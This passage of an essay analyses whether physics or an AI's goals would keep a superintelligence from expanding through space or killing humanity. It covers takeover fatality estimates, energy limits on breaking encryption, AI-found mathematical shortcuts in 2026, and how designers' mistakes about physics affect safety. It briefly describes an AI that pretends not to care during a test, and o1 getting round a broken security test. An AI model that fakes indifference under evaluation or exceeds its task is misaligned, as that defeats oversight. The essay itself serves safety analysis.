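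To spare Earth, an AI would have to do more than let some sunlight through. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book explains in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that a gap in a swarm of solar collectors would have to follow Earth around its orbit. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet. It would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the rock to build probes. Leaving the oceans and rock alone would slow it down.

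In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a reason that has nothing to do with resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another that might become a rival, so the first might find it easier to kill us than to watch us.

### How much concern would be enough?

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that an AI would need to care about us to spare us, but thinks very slight concern might be enough. He estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay, because keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month.

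At the rate galaxies move out of reach, a month's delay loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the affectable universe, which is within Christiano's range.

Christiano argues that people would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on many things. For humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods that most people think don't exist. Preferences seem to form messily, so he finds it hard to be confident that an AI's preferences would include no concern for the civilization that made it.

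Whether slight concern is enough depends on how slight it is. With 10²¹ stars in reach, losing 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of them to a month's delay means losing 15 billion stars. An AI that wants as many stars as possible will accept that delay only if it values our survival more than those stars. It would wait if it valued us as much as one large galaxy, but not if it valued us only as much as a single star. By comparison, the sunlight that falls on Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

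For an AI with a linear goal, a richer universe can make Earth less safe. If the affectable universe held ten times as many stars, a month's delay would put ten times as many out of reach. If dark energy fades to nothing, delay puts no galaxy permanently out of reach, and an AI that cared much less about us might still spare us. An AI whose goal is bounded and almost fully met would lose almost nothing by waiting in either case.

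Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's concern for humans has to be of exactly the right kind. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same companion site, describes a hypothetical AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, since they are so numerous. Or it might change us to suit its other preferences, much as a kind person with enough power might redesign the parasites that eat other animals alive.

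These examples show that concern could go badly wrong, but not how often. Christiano himself thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. His main reasons are that AIs might fight each other for control, that a weak AI might need to kill people to win, and that an AI might have other preferences that conflict with our survival, such as wanting results quickly.

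Ryan Greenblatt takes a similar position in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He thinks an AI would probably have some small motive to keep us alive, but sees about a 20 per cent chance that it would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, or several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. An AI might also boil the oceans but keep us alive in a shelter.

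The two sides largely agree about physics but disagree about what AIs will want. From the size of space, we can estimate that an AI would give up only a tiny share of the resources it could reach by sparing us. Whether it would do so depends on its goals and on how much competition it faces.

### Can physics limit what an AI can do?

Some people argue that an AI could not do certain harmful things even if it tried. A well-known example is breaking encryption by trying every possible key. A 256-bit key, which is a secret number used to scramble messages, has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values, and trying them all would supposedly take more energy than anyone could ever have.

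We can use Landauer's limit to calculate the minimum energy needed to erase one bit for each key. A real search would need many more operations than that.

| Temperature | Energy needed | Matter that would supply it, if turned entirely into energy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules | 1.9 billion Suns |
| 2.7 K | 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules | 17 million Suns |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁴⁶ joules | 6 per cent of the Sun |
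| 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰ K (the horizon's temperature) | 2 × 10²⁴ joules | 27,000 tonnes |

The argument holds against anyone who has only the Solar System's resources and wants an answer soon. At 300 K, the search would use the Sun's whole output for about 3 × 10²² years. But an AI that controlled a galaxy would have enough energy for the search, and so would one that waited until space was extremely cold, although the message would no longer matter to anyone by then. A reversible computer with a low error rate would also need far less energy.

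A more serious problem is that the attacker might not need to try every key. It could steal the key, trick somebody into revealing it, or discover that the program didn't choose it randomly. It could also use a better algorithm. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm would let a quantum computer find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps. At one erased bit per step, the energy needed at 300 K falls to about 10¹⁸ joules, which Earth absorbs from the Sun in eight seconds.

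Grover's method would still take too long to find the key. At 10¹⁵ steps a second, 2¹²⁸ steps take about 10 quadrillion years, and a million quantum computers working in parallel would be only a thousand times faster than one. Mathematicians know much faster methods for breaking some other kinds of encryption.

The energy calculation limits only one way of reading the message, which is to try every key. Suppose an AI would have a 10⁻³⁰ chance of success if it had to try every key, but has a 1 per cent chance of finding a shortcut. Its chance of reading the message is then about 1 per cent, and a more careful estimate of the energy wouldn't change that.

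The same mistake can occur in physics. The Margolus–Levitin theorem is correct, but Jordan's design showed that it doesn't limit computing speed in the way many physicists had thought.

Arguments that physics will cap AI's effect on the economy can have this problem too. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that such arguments rarely establish how much growth the limits would rule out.

### Two assumptions that failed in 2026

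The encryption argument relies on physics for the energy needed per step, but on mathematical assumptions for the number of steps. In late 2026, AI models overturned two assumptions of this kind.

The first concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle about whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values to check. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that computer scientists had assumed the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n.

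Anthropic disproved this in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The "o(n)" in the title means the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If it grew like the square root of n, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, and a computer has checked the proof. An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result.

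Every proof that relied on the old assumption lost its support, but no practical computation became faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

The second failure could have practical consequences. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". People had therefore been relying on a false assumption.

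Both failures were mathematical. No computer erased a bit using less energy than Landauer's limit allows, and neither result is evidence that the horizon will move or that probes can travel faster than light. But both results show that an argument about physical limits can fail even when all its physics is correct.

Human experts had studied both assumptions for years before AI models overturned them. So an argument that an AI cannot do something because no shortcut exists becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at finding shortcuts.

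The damage was limited where people had an independent fallback. According to the statement, the newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their systems to them by mid-2027.

### Whose physics is wrong?

Physical laws constrain an AI whatever it believes, so an AI that tries to travel faster than light will fail. But the claim that an AI would not bother to expand is a prediction about its choices, which depend on what it believes. Designers therefore have to consider that either they or the AI could be wrong about physics.

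If the designers are wrong about physics, the AI may be able to do something they thought impossible, such as making a baby universe inside a sealed laboratory. Their safety argument then fails even though the AI has obeyed every rule.

Designers who understand physics perfectly can still be surprised by an AI that gets physics wrong. For example, an AI might become convinced that wormholes exist and take apart a planet to look for them, even if its makers know that it will never find one.

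The opposite error can make an AI look safe. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible but wrongly believes that no probe could survive a journey between stars, so it doesn't try to build one. If it learns that probes can survive, it immediately has a reason to start, even though its goal hasn't changed. If thousands of copies of the AI share the false belief, they may all start building probes at once when it is corrected.

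Ordinary testing can't easily distinguish this AI from one that has no interest in other stars, because neither tries to reach them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people, who may seem to have no wish to rule the universe but have never been offered it. Designers could show an AI fake evidence that interstellar travel is easy and watch what it does. That might expose the paperclip maker, unless it suspected a test and pretended not to care.

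Keeping the AI ignorant is not a promising solution. Companies want AIs that do scientific research, and an AI that is good at research is likely to discover its own mistakes. An AI designed to be unable to accept a particular theory might explain the evidence in some bizarre way, like the diamond maximizer that could believe only in indivisible atoms.

If the designers and the AI share a mistake about physics, everything may go well until one of them notices it, and a very capable AI would probably notice first.

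### How well tested are the premises?

Physical premises differ enormously in how much evidence supports them:

| Premise | Evidence | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The second law of thermodynamics | No known exception in any large system | Getting work from heat at one even temperature |
| Nothing outruns light through the space around it | A century of tests | Reaching the nearest star in less than four years |
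| Landauer's limit | Follows from the second law, and experiments on microscopic beads agree | Erasing a bit with less than kT ln 2 of energy |
| The horizon has a temperature | Well-supported theory, but no measurement | Cooling for free below 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K |
| Nobody can use wormholes or baby universes | No evidence that either exists, but no proof that they can't | Getting resources from outside the affectable universe |
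| Dark energy will stay constant forever | Disputed measurements of the past | Reaching galaxies now more than 16.5 billion light years away |

A surprising measurement should change our minds less when it contradicts a limit with a strong record, such as the speed of light. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported neutrinos arriving about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Most of their colleagues expected an error, and the team eventually traced the result to a badly connected cable. An agent that had abandoned relativity because of that one measurement would have been foolish. A similar surprise about dark energy should change our minds more easily, because physicists discovered dark energy only in 1998 and still don't know what it is.

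The best-tested physical premises do little to restrain an expanding AI, and the premises that would limit its gains more tightly are the most likely to be wrong. The second law of thermodynamics and the speed-of-light limit are compatible with an agent that takes 20 billion galaxies. They also don't guarantee a cosmological horizon, a distance beyond which the agent could never reach.

Well-tested premises can still support modest arguments. A probe that leaves today can't return from the nearest star within eight years, whatever its designers invent. Safety measures that needed only eight years' warning could rely on this completely, but an AI that starts on Earth is already close enough to harm us.

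Several arguments can be more reliable than one, as long as they can't all fail together. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for offering two such arguments. The study argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, the ones made by natural cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second argument holds even if the theory of evaporation is wrong.

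Three arguments against expansion that all start from the cosmic horizon are not much better than one, because they can all fail for the same reason. If three independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. But if all three assume constant dark energy, and that assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5 per cent.

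### Arguments from the AI's goals

We could instead argue that an AI will stay at home because of what it wants. If all it wants is to run one city's water supply, it doesn't matter much whether the horizon is 16.5 billion light years away or doesn't exist, so a discovery about dark energy gives it no new reason to leave.

The weakness of this argument is that we know far less about the goals of AIs than about the speed of light. Thorstad describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to seek keys, and when they were plentiful it collected them instead of opening chests. He thinks such mistakes will become rarer as AIs become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations, and that no known example comes close to showing an AI that would disempower humanity. His view is reasonable for situations that resemble an AI's training, but no AI has trained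 in a situation where it could really take a billion galaxies.

Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will stay easygoing, because companies make more money from persistent ones. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and make it output the answer. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI left to run quietly in the woods on a one-kilowatt solar panel, its makers would call it a failure and build another. So even if most AIs had modest goals, one ambitious AI could start an expansion.

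He adds that a modest AI might build an ambitious one. If it accepts any plan good enough for its purpose, it could accept a plan to create a powerful maximizer to do the work. He also expects that at least one part of a complicated goal would always benefit from more energy. These are reasons to check the whole goal and what the AI is willing to build, but they don't show that modest goals are impossible.

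If an AI has a low ceiling on everything it values, it will have little reason to expand even if its designers are badly wrong about cosmology. But if it has a linear goal without their knowing, it will have reason to take every galaxy within reach, however accurate their cosmology is. Designers would therefore learn more about the danger from another year of studying the AI's goals than from a year of measuring dark energy.
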